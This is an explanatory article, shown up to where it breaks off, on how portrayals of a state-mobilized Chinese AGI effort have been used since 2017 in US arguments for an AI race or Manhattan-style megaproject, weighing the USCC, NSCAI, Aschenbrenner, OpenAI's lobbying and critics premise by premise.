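# Portrayals of a state-mobilized China in arguments for a US AI race or megaproject

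## The companies, state bodies and terms the debate is about

Since 2017, American officials, commissions and AI companies have described China as a state that is mobilizing its companies, laboratories and money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many have used that description to argue that the United States must build AGI first, some through a government program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created and which reports to it every year, took that position in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its 2024 report, and asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI.

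Critics dispute both the description and the conclusion. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want AI mainly to improve industry and services. Other China specialists think the description is right. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, published a report titled *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. The disagreement matters because, as ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* points out, Americans who talk of a race assume that China is sprinting toward AGI too.

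### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary. The USCC defined it as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The addition describes something closer to superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The difference affects the argument because a government could want AI that matches humans without believing in superintelligence.

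The usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is even looser, because *tongyong* can mean "general-purpose" as well as "general." Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation of *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Song-Chun Zhu, who directs a state-backed AI institute in Beijing. The translator's note gives both renderings and explains that "general purpose" was chosen because of how Chinese writers usually use the term. Nicholas Bequelin, a China scholar at Yale, writes in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* that *tongyong* simply suggests something in wide use. The term's appearance in an official document is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the officials who wrote it had human-level AI in mind.

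A frontier model is a general AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given time. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the parameters that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, subject to its license. The developer typically keeps the training code and data private. Outsiders can therefore build on the model but cannot recreate it, as the Berlin research institute MERICS explains in *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*.

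State mobilization means that a government sets one goal and directs people, money and equipment across many organizations to reach it. The Chinese term is the "whole-of-nation system" (*juguo tizhi*), and the classic case is the atomic bomb program, Project 596. It was named after June 1959, when the Soviet Union withdrew its promise of a sample weapon. In 1962 the leadership set up a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai to make ministries, factories and laboratories deliver what the project needed, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The state owned those factories and laboratories, employed the scientists and was the only customer for the bomb. Most of the leading Chinese AI models, by contrast, come from companies that the state does not own.

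### The companies and institutes

Five large technology firms and a handful of start-ups account for most of the names that recur in the debate.

| Company | Known for | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing; the Qwen models | Stock-market investors (New York and Hong Kong) |
| ByteDance | The creator of TikTok; the Doubao models | Its founders, employees and private investors |
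| Tencent | The WeChat messaging app; the Hunyuan models | Stock-market investors (Hong Kong) |
| Baidu | Web search; the Ernie models | Stock-market investors (New York and Hong Kong) |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment; the Ascend AI chips | Its employees, through a union body |
| DeepSeek | Low-cost open-weight models | Grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose co-founder started it |
| Moonshot AI | The Kimi models | Venture investors, Alibaba among them |
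| Zhipu (also Z.ai) | The GLM models | Stock-market investors (Hong Kong, since January 2026), with local-government funds among its backers |
| MiniMax | Chatbots and video generation | Stock-market investors (Hong Kong, since January 2026) |

None of the nine is a state-owned enterprise of the kind that built China's railways, but this may not show an outsider how much control the state has over them. The USCC calls some Chinese model-building efforts "ostensibly private." Bequelin's essay in The Ideas Letter describes a sharp social divide between officials, who are "within the system," and entrepreneurs, who are outside it. The entrepreneurs have far more autonomy, but they depend on officials for licenses, credit and a hearing on policy. In 2020 the authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, largely disappeared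 from public view for five years. Companies can also depend on government support. The Jamestown Foundation traces the success of DeepSeek and five other firms in the eastern city of Hangzhou to decades of favorable policies from provincial, city and district governments.

State-backed institutes form a separate group. In 2020, the Beijing municipal government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed the founding of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which Zhu directs. Local government also backs the Shanghai AI Lab. According to Chan's newsletter, High Capacity, such labs play a key role in basic research, technical standards and training. They also supply the companies with people and ideas. Academic and state-backed labs produce much of China's top AI talent and many of its start-ups, according to MERICS.

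MERICS found that China's state support is heaviest in semiconductors, where Huawei coordinates much of the work, and that models and applications get far less direct support. Chan, who denies that Chinese policymakers are pursuing AGI, nonetheless calls the chip effort "Manhattan Project-like." Portrayals of the state's role can therefore differ and still be accurate if one is based on chips and another on chatbots.

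As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are American, and the best Chinese models trail them by some months. In April 2026, Chan put the gap at "several months or more", with American models clearly ahead in mathematics, coding and long autonomous tasks.

### The bodies that plan and pay

The Communist Party sets the general direction, with the Politburo, a body of 24 senior officials, near its top. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues national plans. Under it, the National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning, the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research programs, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides industry. All three deal with AI, and in May 2016 they and a Party group on cyberspace jointly issued a three-year AI program, a year before the State Council issued its own plan.

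Much of the practical work falls to provinces, cities and districts. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, the political scientist Jinghan Zeng (2020) traces their freedom to the market reforms of the late 1970s. Since then, local governments have been mainly responsible for growth in their own territory, and they compete with one another for investment, skilled workers and the central government's favor. Zeng calls the result a federalism with Chinese characteristics, in which local officials may interpret a central policy freely and sometimes ignore it. The central government keeps a strong hold on these officials because their promotion depends partly on measurable performance.

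### What a Chinese plan is

A national plan in this system mainly signals priorities, which ministries and local governments then interpret. It seldom allocates money and is only loosely binding. The standard example is the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (July 2017), which American advocates of a race have cited ever since. The State Council sent it as a notice to every provincial government and central ministry, with an instruction to "carefully implement" it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology followed in December with its own action plan, running to 2020. That document, in DigiChina's *Translation*, has some concrete measures of progress that the broader plan lacked.

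In *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), MacroPolo, then the Paulson Institute's think tank on China, compared the plan with the building of the country's high-speed railways. Central officials drew up the rail network, state-owned enterprises largely built it, and the government spent about $360 billion on 13,670 miles of track in a decade. The AI plan also has an ambitious goal set from the top, but MacroPolo judged it closer to a "wish list." In English translation, the strategic objectives take up 530 words and the tasks 6,704, ranging from brain-inspired chips to parcel sorting and smart fisheries. Ambitious mayors pick items that suit their cities and pay for them with whatever tools are available. One Nanjing development zone put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI venture fund, and a branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking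 people on camera.

Local choices shape what China gets from a national plan. MacroPolo mapped local projects and found that they leaned heavily toward particular applications and did little for fundamental research. A mayor can show a superior a working camera system within one term of office, but it is harder to produce a theory of learning in that time. MacroPolo noted exceptions. Military projects and the push for domestic AI chips were more top-down. The science ministry had also named four companies as a "national team," though the title mostly recognized firms that were already leading.

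Zeng goes further and argues that local governments acted first. In 2015 and 2016, 14 provinces announced 20 AI plans between them, and after the State Council acted in 2017, some rebranded what they already had to attract central support. On this account, local governments were competing under one slogan, even if from abroad they looked like a nation acting in concert. The count probably makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, since the one early plan Zeng describes, Guangdong's of February 2016, was for "intelligent manufacturing." All 14 provinces also issued further plans after July 2017, which is as consistent with a real response to the State Council as it is with rebranding.

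Other readers saw a more familiar kind of central direction. An analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) called the plan old-school, centrally guided economic development, though it acknowledged that the plan had little concrete detail. The plan's text supports both readings. In one basic principle, the State Council invoked the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings," a stock phrase of the whole-of-nation tradition. In the next, it called for "market-dominant" development, with companies choosing the technical path. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, by Creemers, Triolo and Webster, took a middle view, finding the plan's ambitions grandiose but some of its signals real and worth attention.

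A loose plan can still be effective. Under Internet Plus, an earlier drive to digitize traditional industries, China's central government announced what it wanted, and local governments and private capital supplied the rest. Chinese leaders believe this method worked, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and they are now using it for AI Plus, their initiative to spread AI through the economy. For the American argument, the open question is whether a method that spreads a technology widely could also concentrate effort on one very hard technical goal.

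### The 2030 goal in English

The plan has three steps. By 2020, Chinese AI was to be in step with the most advanced countries, with a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, there were to be major breakthroughs in basic theory and an industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030, China's theories, technologies and applications should reach world-leading levels, "making China the world's primary AI innovation center" (DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017), with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

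English translations of the 2030 goal differ. The state-run China Daily (2017) wrote of "a major center for AI innovation," MERICS also uses "major," and the CFR analysis uses "premier." The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean "main" or "major," and Chinese has no articles to distinguish "the" center from "a" center. Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford who studies the origins of the race narrative, raised the point on the podcast Computer Says Maybe. Siegel thought "a primary center" was the more measured reading but declined to call it conclusive.

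The choice of adjective matters less than the dispute suggests. Even in China Daily's milder version, China would lead the world in AI technology and applications by 2030, so any fair translation conveys the ambition to lead. The same article quoted Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, denying that China aimed to challenge other countries' standing. An official would deny this whether or not it was true, and the State Council itself had called AI a new focus of international competition and listed national defense among its uses.

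Headlines distorted the plan more than translators did. One news story, preserved in a forum's *Chinese Economics Thread*, was headlined "World dominance in three steps," a phrase that does not appear in the plan's objectives. A business news site headlined its report *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017), but the article itself described China becoming "a major center" by 2030. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily have mistaken a plan to lead a field of research for a bid to dominate the world.

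Analysts also disagree about whether the plan mentions AGI at all. CSET has stated that China used the plan to announce an intent to create AGI. Chan replies in High Capacity that the Chinese term occurs once, in passing, in a line about mathematical models and theories. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* likewise found that the plan and the documents that followed it rarely mention general systems. Chan's position is more convincing for 2017, because one ambiguous phrase among hundreds of research topics is weak evidence of a national goal, though Chinese leaders' aims may have changed since then.

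By December 2017, before translators had settled these questions, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had posted *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (2017). The article's full headline includes the claim that the United States must match that push.

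## How a mobilized China has been invoked in US arguments since 2017

Frank Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* summarizes a New Yorker investigation of Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive. The magazine reported that, beginning in 2017, Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials in private that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project." He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government money for the United States to keep up. When officials pressed him for a source, he answered, "I've heard things."

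US intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." Landymore takes this to mean that Altman made the story up, but Altman could have believed the rumor and still used it as a sales pitch. Either way, it was hearsay that the agencies could not confirm.

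The New Yorker also described what OpenAI's staff called the "countries plan." Greg Brockman, another co-founder, mused about playing powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, called it a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would need to fund OpenAI, because refusing would be "kind of dangerous." OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit. The pitch only needed each government to fear that another might pay, whether or not any country had an AGI program.

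### A commission asks for "whole-of-nation action," 2021

In public, the argument was milder at first and had little to do with AGI. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing such a race to the State Council's plan. Booz Allen, a defense contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, soon put out a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military.

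The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created, gave the argument official standing in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its 15 members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). After two years' work, they approved a 750-page report warning that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's leader in AI within a decade if current trends did not change.

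Schmidt's vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. They pointed to its ambition to lead the world within a decade and to its use of AI for surveillance and repression. They wrote about AI in general and did not mention AGI or allege a single concentrated Chinese program.

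Schmidt and Work asked for "whole-of-nation action," a phrase close to the Chinese term for state mobilization. They wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, a new academy to train digital specialists for government, and perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking. They called another $40 billion for federal AI research "a modest down payment" and foresaw hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years. They cited as a precedent the Interstate Highway System, to which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956 (about $96 billion in 2021 dollars). Their commission also sought a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, according to Transformer.

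This was a program for competing across a broad front, with no single technical goal. Schmidt and Work worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the biggest breakthroughs, so they wanted federal money to "expand and democratize" research. Jodi Xu Klein of the South China Morning Post reported the commission's view that the United States could compete with China without ending joint research or cutting off all technology trade.

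### A China that has not woken up yet, 2024

AGI moved to the center of the argument after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Transformer, policy circles in Washington took up the ideas that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever reached it first. In 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, proposed that a group of allied countries scale up AI quickly while denying their rivals key chips.

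The best-known version of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner brought the idea into the mainstream, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government could set up and secure such a program.

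Aschenbrenner portrayed China very differently from Altman. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his essay on China, he wrote that American companies had bet far more on AI than anyone in China had, and that the best Chinese models were at most comparable to those of second-tier American labs. He expected this to change "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI." He argued that China was not mobilized for AGI but could mobilize quickly once its leaders decided to.

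Most of Aschenbrenner's evidence was about what China could do. Chinese factories could already make chips at 7 nanometers, the process used for Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of a few years earlier. Huawei's Ascend 910B seemed to be only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar. Aschenbrenner thought electricity would limit the largest data centers more than chips would, and China had built about as much new generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. He also thought China could steal American algorithms or trained models because the labs guarded them so badly. He admitted that the number of chips China could make was a critical open question.

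Aschenbrenner was less sure about what Chinese leaders would do. He thought they might prove incompetent, or regulate AI heavily because they saw it as a threat to the Party, but he "wouldn't count on it." He recommended assuming that a full Chinese effort would come. He agreed that China was not racing when he wrote, so a critic has to show that Chinese leaders are unlikely to change course, or that they would find it hard to catch up if they did.

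Aschenbrenner's estimate of the stakes was unusually high. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological edge of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition had 292 dead and Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000. He also argued that a lead mattered for safety, because a country two years ahead would have time to pause and check that its systems were under control, but one only two months ahead would not.

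In *IV. The Project*, another essay in the series, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He described his main claim as a forecast, but he also recommended the project, calling it "the only sane" option available.

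### The USCC asks for an AGI program

The USCC formally proposed the idea in November 2024 as the top recommendation of its annual report. Its "Manhattan Project-like program" would rely on private companies. Congress would give the executive branch funding and multiyear authority to contract with leading AI, cloud and data center firms. The defense secretary would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's.

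The commission's findings on AI in the same chapter give less cause for alarm. USCC staff and commissioners judged that the United States and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips. They found that the United States led in total computing power and cloud services, and led the world in AI models. They also found that the United States and China each had some advantages in data, and that China was having "mixed success" across the key aspects of the competition. The commission said China's problems included a faltering economy, a shortage of highly skilled workers and the inefficiencies of state-directed innovation.

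These findings are compatible with the recommendation, since a leading country may want to protect its lead, and the commission believed that a lead in technologies with first-mover advantages would tip the balance of power. But the argument needs some reason to expect that China could close the gap, and the commission drew its reasons mostly from the history of Chinese technology policy. It began with the atomic bomb program and then discussed the national research programs of 1986 and 1997, which it credited with results including a supercomputer that was for a time the world's fastest. It next discussed Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan that set market-share targets for Chinese products, such as 80 percent for electric vehicles and batteries. The commission cited a newspaper's claim that China had met or exceeded 86 percent of the plan's targets by April 2024.

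This record is a good reason to take Chinese industrial policy seriously, but it is weaker evidence about China's ability to develop AGI. The clearest successes the commission found were in batteries and electric vehicles, which it called manufacturing-intensive. A government can subsidize factories and steer customers to them, but it is much less clear that the same tools would produce a scientific breakthrough. The commission wrote that China still had trouble turning research into groundbreaking innovations.

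The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the recommendation on the day it appeared. He found that the 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages urging the United States to build it. Yet Commissioner Jacob Helberg had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." Lovely asked why the commission had left out solid evidence for this claim if it existed, though he did not claim to know that it was false. He also listed technical errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3," a nonexistent product, and a description of OpenAI as "a closed model." These errors raise doubts about how carefully the commission worked, but they have no bearing on what China wants.

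Lovely showed that the commission had not supported Helberg's claim, but his own evidence on China was also limited, so the claim may still have been true. He relied partly on the 2017 plan, whose targets looked to him like ordinary industrial growth, but a seven-year-old public document is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. When a reader objected, he replied that the commission's failure to find evidence was fairly convincing. It would be more convincing if the commission had clearly looked for evidence, but its chapter also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries, and most of the chapter's history concerns technology policy as a whole.

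Two other commissioners defended the recommendation in an interview with Axios after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Michael Kuiken, who had brought the idea to the commission, said that AGI seemed to be where everyone was headed and that the United States had to be the first mover. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. He thought they should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, said he would worry more if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead." Asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government.

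Kuiken's argument is better than Helberg's because it does not depend on an unestablished fact, and DeepSeek had just shown that surprises happen. But if policymakers should always assume that China may be further ahead than it looks, no evidence about China could count against the program. The same assumption would justify a crash program in any technology where being first mattered. Kuiken therefore needs a separate argument that the stakes in AGI are high enough, and the downsides of racing small enough, to act without such evidence. DeepSeek is also an awkward example of mobilization, since it grew out of a hedge fund.

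Schriver and Kuiken had become chair and vice chair by November 18, 2026, when the commission released its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). Its AI chapter, "Silicon to Sovereignty," covers China's "bid to control the AI stack from wafer to weights," meaning everything from chips to trained models. The commission's published list of the year's topics includes the AI stack and China's use of data, but not AGI. The list doesn't show whether the commissioners still want their AGI program. But the chapter's title describes a different ambition, because China could try to control every layer of its AI industry without trying to reach AGI first.

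### OpenAI's requests and the AI Action Plan, 2025

In early 2025 the White House invited proposals for an AI Action Plan. In OpenAI's proposal, Christopher Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, described a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and listed four strategic advantages China had. One was an authoritarian state's ability to "quickly marshal resources," including data, energy, technical talent and the money to build a domestic chip industry. Another was the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program, which Lehane expected Beijing to use to spread Chinese AI. He attributed the other two to the rules of democratic countries. American states were passing AI laws that were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and Chinese developers could ignore copyright limits that American developers had to respect.

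Lehane's main evidence was DeepSeek's R1. He rated it "at best on par with several US models" but took it as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. He also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled." He gave no evidence of subsidies, and his evidence of control was that Chinese laws oblige the company to hand over user data on demand. Such laws give the state power over DeepSeek, but the state can demand data without directing the company's research.

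OpenAI's requests went well beyond research funding:

- **State laws:** Companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government would get relief from state rules on frontier models. Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year.
- **Copyright:** The government would protect AI companies' ability to train on copyrighted material under the doctrine of fair use.
- **Infrastructure:** The government would offer tax credits, loans and purchase commitments, and might waive some environmental reviews on national security grounds.
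- **Government business:** Agencies would approve and buy AI tools faster, and would pay for custom models for national security.

The title of Meyer (2025), *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, suggests that press coverage concentrated on the legal requests. On copyright, Lehane argued that if Chinese developers could train on everything and Americans could not, "the race for AI is effectively over." The argument has some force but does not depend on state mobilization. Chinese companies that competed fiercely with one another and ignored Beijing's wishes would pose the same problem, as long as nobody enforced American copyrights against them.

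*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released on July 23, 2025, describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In its opening lines, quoted by Asia Times, the plan says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and it compares the contest to the space race. These lines justify racing by the rewards of winning and do not describe any Chinese program.

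The plan has more than 90 policy actions, covering faster innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. Some resemble OpenAI's earlier requests. The full text, archived as the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), tells federal officials to look for regulations that hinder AI. It also opposes sending federal AI money to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but leaves states free to pass "prudent" laws that do not unduly restrict innovation.

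By this point the goal of the race had changed. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong," as Transformer reports. David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, said winning meant that the world would run on American technology and not China's. The USCC in 2024 and the White House in 2025 both called for a race with China, but evidence that China had no interest in AGI would have weakened only the USCC's case, because the White House's race was for customers and technical standards.

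### Who gains from the picture

Of the people who made these arguments, only Altman and Helberg said outright that China was already racing for AGI or running a project to build it, and neither gave evidence in public. Some critics say the portrayal is popular because it is useful to the people who promote it. According to Transformer, some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns," while others want government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns.

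Some people who invoked China in these arguments ran companies with government contracts or invested in AI infrastructure. Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares AI training data, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "America Must Win the AI War." Scale AI had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. Palantir, a data-analysis company whose chief executive, Alex Karp, also warned of Chinese dominance, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Shortly after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers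 and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

Opponents of regulation invoked China before the AGI debate began. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) traces this argument through disputes over antitrust, privacy and public spending. In 2018, a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies." In 2021, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that proposed antitrust laws would endanger national security. Former senior defense officials then made a similar argument in a letter, and Politico found that all 12 signatories had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

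Lobbyists contrasted American restrictions with the freedom they said Chinese firms had, but AI Now pointed out that Beijing was then enforcing antitrust law more strictly against Alibaba and Tencent and writing new data protection laws. AI Now did not vouch for how well China enforced the privacy laws, and it noted that some analysts saw the antitrust campaign as a way to make companies follow state policy. Even so, Beijing was clearly willing to burden its own leading companies. AI Now also found it contradictory that advocates contrasted American free enterprise with a Chinese command economy and then asked for American industrial policy.

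The argument did not always win. In July 2021, President Biden signed an order stating that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not tolerance of domestic monopolies. Later campaigns were better funded. In 2024, a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." In August 2025, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they said would help China gain AI superiority. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* calls the race with China the Trump administration's "headlining message" and says that companies that called themselves "pro-regulation" throughout 2023 have been fickle.

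Critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which the article identifies as a past donor to OpenAI and a funder of two research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's China policy. Such interests do not make either side's claims about a race wrong. The holdings of Aschenbrenner's fund, for example, do not change how much generating capacity China has.

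Motives are also hard to establish. The NonZero Newsletter, whose writer admits to having no way to know Altman's mind, proposes a test. If lobbying goals drive the alarm about China, the companies that warn most loudly about China should also lobby hardest. This is a fair first step, but a positive result could also reflect sincere fear, since a company that feared China would lobby hard for policies it thought would help.

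Advocates would give better evidence of sincerity by asking for things that cost them money. Some have, but the examples are modest. Lehane proposed that the government require AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts" of computing power, which would cost OpenAI something, though probably far less than it stood to gain from its other requests. Aschenbrenner's project would take control away from the heads of AI labs and put the labs' researchers under constant monitoring, but he had already left OpenAI, and his fund invests in the industries that would build the project's data centers.

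On export controls, companies' views mostly follow their interests. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter limits on chip sales to China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the limits "misguided" and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." Critics would find it harder to attribute the USCC commissioners' views to self-interest, because they advise Congress and sell nothing in that role, although one of them, Helberg, also advised Palantir's chief executive.

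A speaker's motives matter most when outsiders cannot check the claim. Anyone can look up how much generating capacity China has built or read the State Council's plan. But Altman's "I've heard things" gave officials only his word, and he was asking them for billions of dollars.

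## The argument from a mobilized China, premise by premise

Few of the officials and executives who have invoked China since 2017 have spelled out every step of their reasoning. The full argument has five premises, and its conclusion is that the United States should race for AGI or build a megaproject to reach it.

| Premise | Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
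| Aim | The Chinese state is trying to build AGI | Orders or budgets that make human-level AI a national goal | Programs that use the term but pay for ordinary applications |
| Coordination | The state can direct companies and laboratories toward that goal | Companies pooling chips, staff or results on official instructions | Companies duplicating one another's work; officials surprised by the results |
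| Resources | The effort is big enough to succeed | Money, chips and power concentrated at a few very large sites | Funds spread over many small projects; a shortage of advanced chips |
| Stakes | The first country to reach AGI will dominate the others | AI speeding up AI research so much that a small lead keeps growing | Rivals matching each advance within months |
| Remedy | Racing, or a megaproject, is the right American response | Signs that it would lengthen the American lead at a tolerable risk | Signs that it would provoke China, or that cheaper measures would work |

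Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it would give a country a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals), that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or likely to race. The table combines the first three assumptions into the stakes premise and divides the fourth into aim, coordination and resources. The division is useful because a government can want AGI without being able to organize the work, or can organize it without having enough chips.

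### Evidence that fits one premise and not another

Analysts often use evidence about companies to infer what the state wants. The Jamestown Foundation, for example, concludes that China's leaders see general intelligence as attainable and necessary, citing in part a remark by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The remark is weak evidence of the Politburo's views, though it is good evidence of what Alibaba wants, or wants investors to believe.

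CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* has a better example, because state bodies took part. In May 2021, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced plans for a platform to support "autonomously controllable AGI." This is some evidence of both aim and coordination, but only at the scale of one city, and the Chinese phrase uses the ambiguous word *tongyong*. However, The Wire China reports that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent. Leaders may ignore their advisers, so this evidence is also indirect.

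Spending is just as easy to misread. In a debate that ChinaTalk staged between an imaginary believer and skeptic, the believer cites a $47 billion round of state investment in semiconductors. The skeptic replies that ordinary economic or military goals could justify the same spending. The skeptic also points to a funding round in which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology named AGI as a focus but didn't provide the means to reach it. The projects called for data centers with 1,024 AI chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

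The stakes premise is a claim about the technology, so evidence about China cannot establish it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) breaks the premise into steps. First, AI takes over AI research, and progress becomes so fast that nobody can catch the leader. The leader then turns its AI into weapons that can easily neutralize any opponent, and keeps control of the AI throughout. Each step could fail. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that the jump in military power would have to come too quickly for rivals to match and also overcome nuclear deterrence.

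The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a country with AGI would still have to apply it to specific tasks at a reasonable cost, which could sometimes prove unworkable. Someone could therefore believe everything Altman said about China and still reject the argument.

### Three pictures of China

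Advocates of racing have relied on three different pictures of China, and an objection that ruins one may barely touch another.

The boldest version of the argument is that China is already mobilized for AGI, as Altman and Helberg claimed. It requires the premises about aim, coordination and resources to be true today, so critics can test it against present facts. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes Chinese developers that compete to survive far more than they coordinate. ByteDance's chatbot competes for users in China, and MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue from international customers. Graylin adds that neither the US nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025, and if that is right, Beijing can hardly have been directing them.

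CNAS concluded more cautiously in August 2026 that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet." That qualification is compatible with the second picture, latent mobilization, which is Aschenbrenner's view that China could mobilize quickly if it chose to. Proof that Chinese companies compete today does little to weaken this view, because its supporters already accept that they do.

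In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares China to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. He expects the developments that alarm Washington, such as AI automating software engineering, to alarm Beijing too. The comparison overstates China's position, because Google already designed its own AI chips and employed many of the field's leading researchers.

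Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman make a similar prediction in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay. If the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, they write, China would probably start racing "overnight." But leaders can change a policy overnight and still need years to build chip factories and data centers. Sullivan and Feldman also assume in this scenario that catching up is hard.

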